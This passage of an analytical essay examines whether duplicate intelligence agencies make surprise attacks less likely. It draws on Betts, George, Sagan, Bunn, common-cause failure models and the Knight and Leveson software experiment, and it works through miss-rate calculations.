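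The Bay Area's overlap got a harsher test in 1989, when the Loma Prieta earthquake closed the Bay Bridge. According to ACCESS Magazine's *Redundancy*, drivers used other bridges, and many commuters switched to the trains, whose tunnel under the bay had much unused capacity. Before the earthquake, an auditor could have called that capacity waste. The earthquake also shows how physical separation protects a system, since it closed the bridge but left the tunnel usable.

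Bendor's third case was Minneapolis-St. Paul, where organizations competed over transit planning. Planners are more like warning analysts than bus drivers are, because they produce judgments. But planners can spend years comparing proposals and know who their rivals are and what they propose, while an analyst may have only days to judge an adversary that is hiding its plans. The study covered only three cities, which differed in many ways besides how they organized transit, so it is better evidence that redundancy can work in government than of how much it helps.

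Unlike a comparison of cities, an experiment can hold the task constant. In 1976, Dan Felsenthal and Eliezer Fuchs tested the arrangement of backups experimentally by comparing five designs for redundant organizations. A later experiment, *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997), gave people a routine error-checking task and varied their position in a redundant system. Redundancy strengthened or weakened people's sense that they were accountable for the result, depending on the status of the redundant system. People who felt accountable were more accurate and spent longer on the task.

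That finding matters for warning because people can become less careful when they have a backup. If each of three agencies relaxes because the other two are watching, and its miss rate rises from 20 percent to 30 percent, all three together miss 2.7 percent of attacks instead of 0.8 percent. That is still far better than the 20 percent that one alert agency would miss. But a routine checking task is much simpler than intelligence analysis, and the people doing it can find out whether they were right. Agencies could plausibly become even less careful in a job where years pass without a test.

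### Rivals in front of the president

Extra agencies cannot replace the president, but they can make the president more likely to hear about disagreements. In a single hierarchy, officials who disagree tend to settle the matter among themselves, so the person at the top receives one agreed position. When those officials work for separate organizations, each has a chief who can take the disagreement higher.

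In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Alexander George (1972) designed a system to use such disagreements in foreign policy decisions, though not in warning. He wanted presidents to hear a structured debate among advocates from different parts of the government, or from outside it if nobody inside would defend an important option. He called this a mixed system because a central manager organizes the debate but does not suppress it. He rejected both a central staff that discourages disagreement and unregulated bargaining, in which the most powerful agency can win with a poor argument.

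An example in the notes to *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* shows that separate departments may not be enough without a manager at the center to raise a question. Only the US Army really wanted biological weapons, and within the Army mainly the branch that specialized in them. Yet the question of whether to keep them did not reach the president, because neither the secretary of defense nor the secretary of state would accept the political consequences of recommending a change. According to the foreign policy scholar I. M. Destler, whom the paper cites, formal studies ordered by the White House made an important contribution to President Nixon's decision to renounce the weapons.

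Debate of this kind works only if the advocates have comparable resources. George counted not only money and staff but also other sources of influence, which can include the president's trust, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and allies in Congress and the press. The manager should make up for large differences, and George's notes recommend staffing interagency groups with people competent and persuasive enough to argue effectively. The Challenger engineers had a chance to speak, but they lacked the kind of evidence that NASA's managers respected.

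The debate also needs a neutral manager to make sure someone speaks for each serious option and to look for malfunctions before they affect the president's choice. In *Multiple Advocacy*, a reply published the same year, Destler (1972) doubted that such a manager would have enough influence. This is a real difficulty, because presidents tend to rely on advisers whose opinions they value. A manager who never offers an opinion may find it hard to keep the president's attention, but offering opinions would make the manager another advocate, with better access than the rest.

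Finally, multiple advocacy requires time for debate. George recognized that a crisis makes this harder just when a president most needs to hear several sides. Much warning work is done under that kind of pressure. His design therefore suits questions that stay open for months, such as whether a rival power is preparing for war, much better than a report that missiles are in the air. If a threat left only minutes to respond, the competing advocates would have to settle in advance what evidence should count.

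The experimental support is modest. George discusses a study by Joseph Bower, who simulated 58 budget committees of three Harvard business students each. Members had the same goals in some committees and different goals in others. George concluded from the study that conflict can help a group solve a problem but can also keep it from reaching agreement. He suggested that a leader who listens and then decides might keep the benefit of conflict and avoid much of the harm. Bower's committees had no such leader, so the study did not test this suggestion.

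A president could get disagreement more cheaply by telling a staff member to play devil's advocate. George was wary of this, and in his notes he cites James Thomson's account of the Vietnam War, in which officials "domesticated" their devil's advocates by letting them object and then carrying on as before. An agency with its own evidence, staff and reputation is harder to treat that way, and its people believe what they are arguing. That is the best reason to fund rival agencies, though a president can still ignore them.

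The National Interest's *Unintelligent Design* notes that the same people often call for agencies to work together more closely and for less groupthink, without noticing that these aims conflict. George's design addresses the conflict by centralizing management of the debate while leaving opinions dispersed. It is therefore compatible with a lead body meant to bring disagreements to the president, but not with one meant to resolve them beforehand.

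### Is the second body worth its cost?

One objection to duplication is that it wastes money. *Unpacking the Various Meanings of Redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) quotes former Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's version: "A person performing a redundant task is not contributing to our defense." Budgets are finite, so every unnecessary copy takes money from something useful. National Review (2016) argued that abolishing the office of the Director of National Intelligence and moving its duplicative organizations into the CIA would save at least $1 billion.

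Tanji, who spent nearly 20 years in US intelligence, criticized duplication in *Time for Consolidation*. Agencies build small copies of each other's capabilities because a distant office with a different boss may be slow to help. They then poach each other's talent and spend many hours defending programs that are much like others nearby. Tanji proposed having one agency for each function. The poaching is a serious point against duplication, since it worsens the shortage of experts that worried the 9/11 Commission.

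The value of another warning body depends on how much damage a missed warning would allow. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an attack each year, and a timely warning would prevent $1 trillion of damage. At the earlier miss rate of 20 percent, adding a second independent body is worth $1.6 billion a year, a third $320 million, and a fourth $64 million. If each body costs $1 billion a year, the government should pay for two. If the attack would do ten times the damage, it should pay for three. Shared errors would lower all these values, and nobody knows the probability of an attack. Still, the calculation shows why an auditor who sees the yearly expense of a duplicate body can disagree with a warning officer who values it for an attack that may never come.

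The objection is much stronger against some duplicates than others. Blanken and Lepore sort them by whether the units are alike or different, and by whether the government uses everything they produce or only the best result. More armored divisions add capacity, because an army can use all of them at once. A second communications line is a spare, because the message has to get through only once. The US nuclear forces pursue one mission with bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, so that a weakness in one need not affect the others.

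One correct warning is enough, just as only one copy of a message needs to arrive. Identical backups work well against a cut cable but are of little use against a bad assumption, which calls for bodies that work differently. The least useful duplicate is an expensive near-copy. In the 1950s, the Air Force and the Army each developed a medium-range missile, Thor and Jupiter, which one general called "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet." Blanken and Lepore blame this duplication on the services' desire to expand. Two warning agencies with the same sources, training and contractors would deserve the same criticism.

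Duplicates can also exist without a good reason. *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (Doran, 2011) notes that the US government had more than 100 programs for surface transportation and 82 to ensure the quality of teachers. Doran, a law professor, attributes such numbers to Congress's committees, whose jurisdictions overlap and whose members gain by creating programs of their own. The committees seldom consider reliability. Coordinating the programs adds costs beyond their budgets, and poor coordination can defeat the purpose of all of them.

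Doran's preferred reform would encourage redundancy when Congress designs programs and discourage it when agencies carry them out. A similar division would make sense for warning, with several bodies judging the evidence but only one sending out the alert and instructing the armed forces or the police. The government would pay for extra analysts but not for extra command centers, and the public would not receive conflicting instructions.

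Legislators also have to choose between unification and redundancy in their own committees. O'Connell (2006), in *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence*, weighed that choice for both the intelligence agencies and their congressional oversight, and the two affect each other. If Congress merges the agencies and puts them under a single committee, one blind spot in that committee can leave a mistake unchallenged. If every agency keeps its own committee, each committee has a reason to protect its agency, and agencies that do nearly the same work survive. A committee that oversees several rival agencies is better placed, because it can compare their past judgments, see which agency caught what the others missed, and stop funding one that never adds anything.

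## The case that some warning failures happen under any structure

Congress can compare rival agencies and reward the better one, but it cannot make a president believe a warning. Writing after the Vietnam War and a round of congressional inquiries into the agencies, Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable and that reorganizing the agencies cannot prevent them. He thought the major failures to anticipate attacks had come mainly from the psychology of leaders, and much less from analysts overlooking the evidence.

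Betts used "intelligence failure" broadly enough to include cases in which a president ignored a timely warning, because he thought analysis and decision-making constantly affect each other. For example, analysts who have seen a leader dismiss one warning may phrase the next more cautiously.

### Why good evidence is not enough

Betts named three barriers to accurate analysis, the first of which is ambiguous evidence. An agency may have too little evidence, or so much that the reports conflict. Choosing which kind of report to trust does not solve the problem. A Senate committee found that before the Cyprus crisis of 1974, officials had paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. Before the Middle East war of 1973, people had disregarded the warning signs because finished analysis played down the chance of war. A rule that leaders should always prefer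 finished analysis would have helped in 1974 but done harm in 1973.

Leaders may respond to an ambiguous warning by waiting for a clearer one. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, criticizes the custom of sorting warnings into "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" because it gives policymakers a false sense of security. They can put off a decision until an unambiguous warning arrives, and it may not arrive in time.

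The second barrier is that analysts hedge when the evidence conflicts. A 2012 E-International Relations essay on Betts's theory explains that a heavily hedged estimate tells leaders little new and lets them pick out whatever suits their policy. Betts's notes include an example from Vietnam. The CIA had been writing critical assessments of American bombing since 1964 but occasionally produced more hopeful papers on the war. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, drew President Johnson's attention to one of the hopeful papers.

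Reforms also take time and money, and officials let them lapse if they see no practical benefit, which is likely when years pass without an attack. The next disaster may also lead reformers to do the opposite. Steven Aftergood, reviewing Betts's later work for the Federation of American Scientists, recalls that the main recommendation after September 11, 2001, was to share more information. About a decade earlier, after the CIA officer Aldrich Ames turned out to be a Russian spy, overseers had wanted tighter limits on who could see reports about secret operations. Wider sharing makes it easier to connect clues, but it also increases the amount of information a spy can steal.

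Even if analysts overcome all three barriers, leaders may dismiss a correct estimate. The CIA reported on the threat from Osama bin Laden repeatedly between 1998 and 2001, and the president's daily brief of August 6, 2001, covered his determination to attack inside the United States. Senior officials did not meet to consider a draft policy on al Qaeda until September 4. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* describes a similar gap between warning and action before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The warnings were early and correct, but the Western alliance strengthened its military posture only after the war began.

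Dismissing warnings is sometimes reasonable. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 and every year told worried colleagues that their predictions of war were mistaken. "I was only wrong twice," he is supposed to have said. Leaders are also short of time. Betts recalls that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he never had time to read all the intelligence analyses relevant to his work.

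### A new problem for every remedy

Betts reviewed the usual proposals for reform and found each either impractical or a mixed blessing. He held this view for decades. In Betts and Gwertzman's *Terrorism Risks and 'Timeless Problems'*, an interview about an attempt to bomb an American airliner and an attack on a CIA base in Afghanistan, he said reducing one risk sometimes means increasing another.

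Worst-case analysis, which treats every threat as if it were real, is expensive and dulls people's reactions. If an army goes on alert every time a neighbor holds an exercise, its officers will soon treat alerts as routine.

Betts observed that rivalry between agencies tends to return after a consolidation meant to end it, and that merging staff and resources creates new problems. In his 2007 book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, he applied the same doubt to fusion centers, where analysts from several agencies work together on one subject. The commission that investigated the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons had recommended more of these centers in 2005. According to Dujmovic's (2007) review of the book in the CIA's journal, Betts warned that the centers reduce competitive analysis, leave behind large bureaucracies, and create new "stovepipes," channels that keep information from reaching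 other agencies.

Centralization can reduce competition between agencies. Suppose three agencies each have two specialists on a country's nuclear program. If all six move to a center, they can combine their evidence, but nobody outside the center knows enough to challenge them. If each agency keeps one specialist, those three can still challenge the center, but the center has only three specialists instead of six. With more money, the agencies could eventually train more specialists, but not in the year the center opens.

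Betts also objected to having several bodies argue before the president. He did not believe anyone could create the balance that Alexander George's multiple advocacy requires, because a reorganization can equalize budgets but not competence or influence. Making the advocates equal would strengthen the mistaken ones too, and a non-expert president would then have to choose between experts who disagree.

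A second opinion can make a president less accurate if the president cannot tell which agency is better. Suppose one agency is right about whether an attack is coming 80 percent of the time, and a second, whose errors are independent of the first's, is right 60 percent of the time. A president who hears only the first agency is right 80 percent of the time, while one who hears both and picks at random when they disagree is right only 70 percent of the time. One who always picks the more welcome answer may do worse. The second opinion would be valuable to someone who used disagreement as a reason to collect more evidence.

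Some reformers want a devil's advocate instead. American officials tried to set up such a program after the 1973 war, according to the CIA journal's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, and several past directors of central intelligence saw value in a formal challenge. Betts objected that a staged argument may lend weight to a view that nobody should take seriously. Leaders may also discount the argument because they know someone was assigned to make it, and may then pay less attention to people who really disagree.

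Betts put rewards and penalties for analysts on the same list of flawed remedies. Punishing wrong forecasts gives analysts a reason to hedge, and punishing only missed attacks gives them a reason to warn about everything. But he accepted one complaint about incentives. Military promotion rules had penalized intelligence officers, so competent officers avoided the work. The intelligence branches of the armed services had corrected this by the early 1970s, although the Defense Intelligence Agency had not.

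The last remedy was to make leaders more aware of their own biases. Betts thought few would have the time or interest, and he later wrote that "cognition cannot be altered by legislation." His ideal was a director of central intelligence who was both a first-rate analyst and a skilled politician, and who could explain to the president why the agencies disagreed. Such a director would act much like a lead body that reports disagreement instead of settling it. This ideal depends on finding an unusual director and a president willing to listen at length.

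Betts therefore faulted both consolidation and duplication. He wrote in 2007 that intelligence needs both centralization and decentralization, but that needing both does not make it possible to have both. Leaders cannot insist on hearing many opinions and also demand one agreed view on any single judgment. The conflict is weaker across a whole system, because agencies can share a database and still write separate assessments, as Camacho and Glicksman recommend.

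### An opponent who adapts

Michael Handel, a scholar of strategy, reached a similar conclusion from the 1973 war. His 1977 article *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* puts more weight on the attacker than Betts did. Handel described a paradox of risk, in which a defender may judge a plan unlikely because it is so risky for the attacker, and so fail to guard against it. That makes the plan less risky and gives the attacker more reason to try it.

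When a defender reacts to a warning and the attacker cancels as a result, the analysts who gave the warning can lose credibility, as Betts notes, citing the historian Avi Shlaim. Betts also learned from Handel that Israel's chief of staff, who had wrongly predicted war in May 1973, could not persuade his colleagues in October.

No arrangement of the defender's agencies removes these paradoxes, because the attacker can study the arrangement and plan around it. But some arrangements are harder to plan around than others. An attacker that has to deceive three agencies with different sources needs a more elaborate deception and has more chances to make a mistake.

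### Three meanings of "inevitable"

"Intelligence failures are inevitable" can mean that some failure will happen eventually, that nobody can lower the failure rate, or that the rate can be lowered but not by changing the structure. Only the last two would be reasons not to reorganize.

The weakest claim, that some failure will eventually happen, follows from almost any realistic failure rate. If a country has a 5 percent chance each year of suffering a disaster after a failed warning, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster in 50 years is

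1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

Halving the annual risk leaves a 72 percent chance, so a disaster remains likely even after a very successful reform.

| Annual risk of failure | Chance of at least one failure in 50 years | Average number of failures in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 2.5 |
| 2.5% | 72% | 1.25 |
| 1% | 39% | 0.5 |
| 0.2% | 10% | 0.1 |

Halving the risk is still worthwhile. It prevents an average of 1.25 disasters in 50 years, which is worth $25 billion a year if each disaster would cost $1 trillion. But the public might think the reform had failed, because there would still be a 40 percent chance of another disaster within 20 years, compared with 64 percent without the reform.

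Betts had good evidence that failures will keep happening, since surprise attacks had succeeded against several countries with different agencies and leaders. In 2007 he wrote that even the best intelligence systems "will have big failures." But he accepted in the 1978 article that "marginal reforms may reduce the probability of error." In the 2007 book he proposed a change in procedure, in which a generalist known for exceptional thinking would argue in every major estimate that events might break sharply with the past.

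Some of Betts's best evidence for his claim about structure is a list, taken from Shlaim, of reforms proposed in Israel after the 1973 war. They included a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, more autonomy for civilian intelligence and a central unit to evaluate the evidence. Betts matched each proposal with something the United States had already created, and American intelligence had failed to foresee the war too. The match is imperfect, because the American counterpart to the central unit was the Office of National Estimates, which the government replaced in 1973, but the comparison is a good reason to doubt that any of these reforms guarantees a warning. It doesn't show whether they make one more likely, because a single failure could happen whether the failure rate is high or low.

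Studies of famous surprises have the same limitation. Scholars can find rivalry between agencies before nearly every disaster, but they would need to know how common it was before attacks that the agencies helped to stop, which attract much less attention. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Book Review* (2008) points out that if the police had arrested Mohamed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, months before the attacks, most people would not have noticed. It also criticizes people for demanding reorganization after every public failure without evaluating what it would do.

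A bad outcome can also mislead reformers because a reasonable judgment can turn out wrong. According to The American Interest (2007), Betts thought the mistaken 2002 estimate that Iraq had banned weapons was the proper one on the evidence then available. That is debatable, but even when analysts are right to call events 80 percent likely, one in five of those events will not happen, and reorganizing the analysts will not change that.

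If Betts was right that leaders cause most failures, better agencies can still help, but only to a limited extent. If agencies deliver a correct warning before 80 percent of attacks, and leaders act in time on half of those warnings, the country avoids surprise in 40 percent of cases. Agencies that warned correctly before every attack would raise that to 50 percent. Getting leaders to act in time on three-quarters of warnings would raise it to 60 percent without any improvement in the agencies.

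The calculation treats agencies and leaders as separate, but structure can affect both. A director who meets the president every morning may persuade him when an analyst without that access cannot, and the way an agency groups its desks can determine whether a warning reaches the president at all. Betts's evidence supports the view that reorganization alone will leave many failures in place, but it does not show that structure makes no difference.

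### Faulty organizations, vague warnings and bad leaders

Amy Zegart, who counted 23 opportunities that the CIA and the FBI missed before the September 11 attacks, blamed organizational faults much more than Betts did. She argued that the agencies had failed to adapt after the Cold War. Official and private studies in the 1990s had recommended many reforms, but most of the recommendations led to no action. The attacks are not evidence that reforms nobody tried would have failed.

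Betts could answer that a government's reluctance to reform helps make failure inevitable, but that reluctance can be overcome, as it was over military promotions. The two accounts of September 11 are also more compatible than they first appear. The presidents knew that al Qaeda wanted to attack, but the FBI never connected its information about the plot. Better organization could have helped with that, but it would have done much less to speed up the response to the general threat.

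Eric Dahl, another political scientist, studied attacks that intelligence helped to stop as well as those that succeeded, which is an improvement over studying only disasters. He concluded that leaders are likely to act when a warning is precise and credible, so agencies need better tactical information more than better guesses about an enemy's broad aims. If Dahl is right, a government should care most about which structure collects specific evidence and gets it quickly to someone who can use it.

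In *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, James Wirtz (2024) of the Naval Postgraduate School weighs these replies and reassesses Betts. He takes from Betts the propositions that accurate signals are always somewhere in the "pipeline" before a major failure and that failures are inevitable anyway. In the passages quoted by the blog Talentcel and Narcissism Research, Wirtz objects that good signals before a success do not prove that there were none before a failure. If signals are always present, they cannot explain why one warning works and another does not.

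Wirtz's strongest example is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Charles Allen, then the national intelligence officer for warning, a post devoted entirely to that task, issued a "warning of war" memorandum saying that Iraq would soon be able to occupy much of Kuwait. On July 26 he took satellite images of the Iraqi build-up to the National Security Council. Wirtz considers this warning, given about eight days before the invasion, precise enough to act on, but the administration did nothing to prevent the attack.

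Wirtz also thinks terrorist plots make warning look easier than it is. Police who arrest the wrong suspects risk bad publicity and perhaps exposing a source, but a president who sends troops abroad on a mistaken warning risks much more and will reasonably want better evidence. Part of the difference between Dahl's successes and failures may therefore come from how much officials risk by acting, rather than from the quality of the warning.

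Very clear evidence can be a reason for suspicion, because a deceiver wants false evidence to look clear. Wirtz applies this even to the Battle of Midway in June 1942, the classic American success. Codebreakers knew that the Japanese would attack a place codenamed "AF," and confirmed that it was Midway by having the island report a broken water plant and watching for the Japanese to mention it. Wirtz remarks that if the Japanese had shifted their map grid by one square, "AF" would have meant Honolulu.

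Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott put more of the blame on individuals. Their book *Intelligence Success and Failure* (2017) compares how countries that had been surprised once handled a second threat in the same war. The Soviet Union failed to expect the German invasion of 1941 but was better prepared in the battle for Moscow. Israel was surprised in 1973 but anticipated a second Egyptian offensive within a week. The United States did not learn in the same way in Korea, where the North Korean invasion surprised it in 1950 and China's intervention surprised it again months later. Officers had softened their reports of Chinese troops because General Douglas MacArthur did not want to hear them.

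The pairs are useful because the agencies had little time to reorganize between the two events in each pair. In two of the three pairs the outcome improved anyway, which suggests that leaders can learn without a new structure. But three pairs are a small sample, and a country already at war expects another attack and can see more of the enemy, which could also explain the improvement.

If one person's character can block a warning, it matters how many other routes the warning can take. Wirtz recounts that Stalin's subordinates risked being shot for reporting German preparations, so a second Soviet agency would have helped little if it also reported to Stalin. The obstacle can also be lower down. In 1973, the head of Israeli military intelligence let officials believe that a telephone tap had picked up nothing, when he had never switched it on. Another organization with its own access to the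 tap could have found that out. Bar-Joseph and McDermott's emphasis on individuals therefore supports duplication below the top, although they were addressing a different question.

Wirtz concludes that failure is inevitable but that governments can make it less likely. Warnings have to reach decision-makers in time, and those decision-makers have to understand that they are responsible for responding. In *The Battle of Midway*, Wirtz (2025) stresses that the commanders understood the analysis and used it well, which accounts of the codebreaking tend to overlook. In practice, someone must know before a crisis which official will receive a warning and what that official has the authority to do.

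A warning can succeed in some respects and fail in others. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, rates warnings separately on the quality of the analysis, how well it was communicated and how receptive leaders were. She examined British warnings about COVID-19, American warnings about Russian interference in the 2016 election and European Union warnings before Russia annexed Crimea. The British system is centralized, the American one is decentralized, and the EU depends on its members for intelligence. Performance often varied considerably across the three measures. Ikani did not choose the cases to compare structures, so they cannot show which structure works best, but her method could detect whether a reform improved communication even if leaders still failed to act.

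Wirtz's most practical suggestion, in *The Key to Intelligence Success*, is that governments respond to uncertain warnings with small steps. Wirtz notes that officials seldom get a prediction of a specific event and sometimes prefer to wait, which generally makes their response too late. A leader who thinks the only choices are war and doing nothing will demand near certainty. Governments can instead raise an alert level slightly, send more reconnaissance flights or confront the opponent through diplomats. Wirtz would consider such steps when people in separate offices keep discussing the same odd activity, or when dissenters start to challenge the consensus. Relatively little is lost if the worry proves groundless, and the steps may lead an attacker who was counting on surprise to reconsider.

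## Whether separate organizations make separate mistakes

A second agency prevents a missed warning only if it notices an attack that the first missed. The case for duplication relied on a calculation that assumed errors were independent, so that three bodies that each miss 20 percent of attacks would together miss only 0.8 percent. Agencies of one government read many of the same reports, hire people with similar training and serve the same president, so some of their errors will coincide.

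### What backups cannot fix

Engineers face the same problem with backup pumps and generators. As Rausand and Lundteigen recount in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry led the study of failures with a shared cause, and its first guideline on modeling them dates from 1975. The simplest model, the beta factor, divides each component's chance of failure, q, into two parts. A fraction β comes from a cause that disables every component at once, and the rest is independent. The chance that all n components fail is then about

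βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Suppose each warning body misses 20 percent of attacks, and a quarter of those misses come from a shared cause, such as an informant they all trust. The shared cause makes all the bodies miss the same 5 percent of attacks, and each body misses another 15 percent on its own. Three bodies together miss 5 percent plus 0.15³ (about 0.3 percent), or about 5.3 percent. Adding more bodies shrinks only the second term, so the total can't fall below 5 percent.

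| Share of misses with a common cause | Two bodies | Three bodies | Five bodies | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.8% | 0.03% | 0% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 10% | 5.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 25% | 7.3% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 50% | 11% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 10% |

Even when a quarter of misses are shared, adding a second body cuts the miss rate from 20 to 7.3 percent. A government that already has three such bodies gains almost nothing from a fourth, but it could lower its miss rate to about 3 percent by halving the shared misses.

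The 5 percent floor depends on a strong assumption. *Beta Factor Model*, a guide by the software company PTC, states that every component in the group fails whenever the common cause occurs. That is reasonable for pumps in a flooded room, but an enemy's deception may fool two agencies and not the third. Suppose an enemy attempts a deception before 6.25 percent of attacks, and it fools each agency four times out of five, independently. Deception still causes a quarter of each agency's misses, but three agencies together now miss about 3.5 percent of attacks, and six together miss about 1.6 percent. Adding an agency can therefore be worthwhile even if it has only a small chance of avoiding an error the others share.

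Engineers also have to decide which components are likely to fail together. The NRC, which regulates American nuclear plants, looks for components with a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For warning agencies, the equivalents might be the question they answer, the schools that trained their analysts, the sources they rely on and the political pressure they face.

### When more watchers make things worse

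After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the facilities less secure.

A backup can add a new way for everything to fail. Institutional Investor's *Fail-Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* retells Sagan's example of an aircraft with two extra engines. The extra engines make it less likely that every engine will stop, but they also double the number that could explode and bring down the plane. Suppose each engine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping on a flight and a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding and destroying the plane. The chance of a crash is about 21 in 100 million with two engines and about 40 in 100 million with four, even though four engines will almost never all stop.

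Similarly, every extra bodyguard might be an infiltrator, and a new warning agency gives enemy spies another place to work.

Sagan's second danger is shirking, in which people relax because others are also on watch. Cheng (2005) modeled this mathematically in *Redundancy and Reliability*. Several people watch for the same error, vigilance takes effort, and all receive the same punishment if everyone misses the error. When another watcher joins, the rest have less reason to try hard, so each person's miss rate, p, rises. The chance that all n watchers miss the error is pⁿ, which can rise or fall when a watcher is added.

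Whether extra watchers help depends on how the effort of vigilance changes with p, the share of errors each watcher misses. If the effort is proportional to −ln p, the watchers relax just enough to cancel the benefit of adding more. For example, if one watcher misses 20 percent of errors, three watchers would each miss 58 percent and together still miss 20 percent. If the effort is proportional to 1/p − 1, each of the three misses about 45 percent and together they miss about 9 percent. Cheng's general condition is that more watchers help only if a 1 percent rise in p reduces the effort needed to prevent one more miss by more than 1 percent.

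In Cheng's model, the watchers shirk because they share the punishment. If each agency were punished for its own misses, even when another agency caught the attack, relying on the others would not reduce its expected punishment. This is easier to arrange in a test than in real life, where investigations usually start only after every agency has missed an attack.

Sagan also worried about overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks, as drivers may go faster when they have better brakes. A government with three warning agencies might keep fewer troops on alert. If the three agencies cut the miss rate from 20 to 5.3 percent, but the government relaxes so much that each surprise does four times the damage, the government is worse off than with one agency.

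In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a system could backfire in these ways, but not how often real systems do.

Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, made a similar point in his reply to Sagan, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He agreed that guards affect one another's performance, and added that a site that expands in a hurry may overwork its guards or check recruits less carefully. But he pointed out that nobody had public data on how strong these effects were.

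In Sagan's shirking example, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and every additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn changed this so that each added guard multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds:

| Number of guards | Everyone loses 15 points per added guard | Multiplied by 0.85 | Multiplied by 0.95 |
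|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, two guards are best and six are useless. Bunn thought multiplication was more plausible, because people who have secured dangerous sites often use large guard forces.

Extra guards can also make the others more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. With more colleagues, they might stay and fight. One traitor could be disastrous among five guards facing three attackers, but would matter much less among 20. Bunn concluded that Sagan had given good reasons to think carefully about the size of a guard force, but had not shown that adding guards fails to help. Sagan himself had not recommended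 against larger guard forces.

Bunn has the stronger argument on the numbers, since Sagan's most alarming result depends on an arbitrary choice of subtraction. But Sagan's main point still holds, because in every version the guards together do worse than the standard formula for independent backups predicts.

Agencies may also disagree with a political leader about what the government should do. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) modeled a leader who decides how many agencies should handle a task when the agencies have their own policy preferences. In the model, redundancy can help a leader whose aims differ from the agencies' aims, but it helps less if even one agency wants nearly what the leader wants. When agencies can rely on one another's effort, several may do worse than one. A leader who can take the job away from the first agency may not need a second.

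An air force that wants more bombers has a reason to exaggerate how many the enemy has. A second agency with no stake in bombers could correct the exaggeration, but another office of the same air force probably could not. A president who already has one neutral agency would gain less from adding another, and the first might then make less effort.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Computer scientists have tested independence more directly than anyone could with intelligence agencies. In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, examined a popular proposal for making software reliable. Several teams would write the same program separately, and the computer would run every version and use the majority answer. Supporters assumed that the versions would fail independently.

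Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a small warning program that had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and checked the answers against those of another, heavily tested program.

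Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one program from California failed all of those tests too. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together.

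The students made the same mistakes because they found the same parts of the problem difficult, not because they had copied from each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. The student with the most experience of real-time programming made several of the same mistakes as the others.

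The extra versions still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a single program chosen at random failed about 702 times in a million tests. Two chosen at random both failed about 13 times, and three all failed about once. Two programs failed together about 36 times as often as would be expected if their failures were independent, but a single program failed more than 50 times as often as two failed together. The second comparison matters more to someone deciding whether to pay for a backup, though critics of redundancy tend to cite the first.

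Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* complained that some of the attacks misdescribed the work. The original paper had cautioned that its result might not extend to other programs. A later study, *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, used 20 programs and found that less than 12 percent of the faults were correlated. Most of the shared faults were trivial and easy to find by testing. The two difficult ones both came from ambiguous instructions, which suggests that separate agencies could make the same mistake if a president sends them all the same badly worded question.

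Intelligence analysts are probably more likely than the students to make the same mistakes. They rarely have complete instructions or a way to check their answers, and an enemy may be trying to mislead all of them. The other objection to writing several versions of a program was always cost. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that AI has now made programs cheap enough that people are experimenting with the idea again. But versions written by one AI model may share the same faults, just as organizations that borrow each other's tests for AI systems may miss the same problems.

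### The American estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. Both claims were false. Shared causes can produce a false alarm like this one as well as a missed warning. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) judged the agencies "dead wrong" on almost everything they had said about Iraq's weapons before the war, and its account lets readers trace the sources of their errors.

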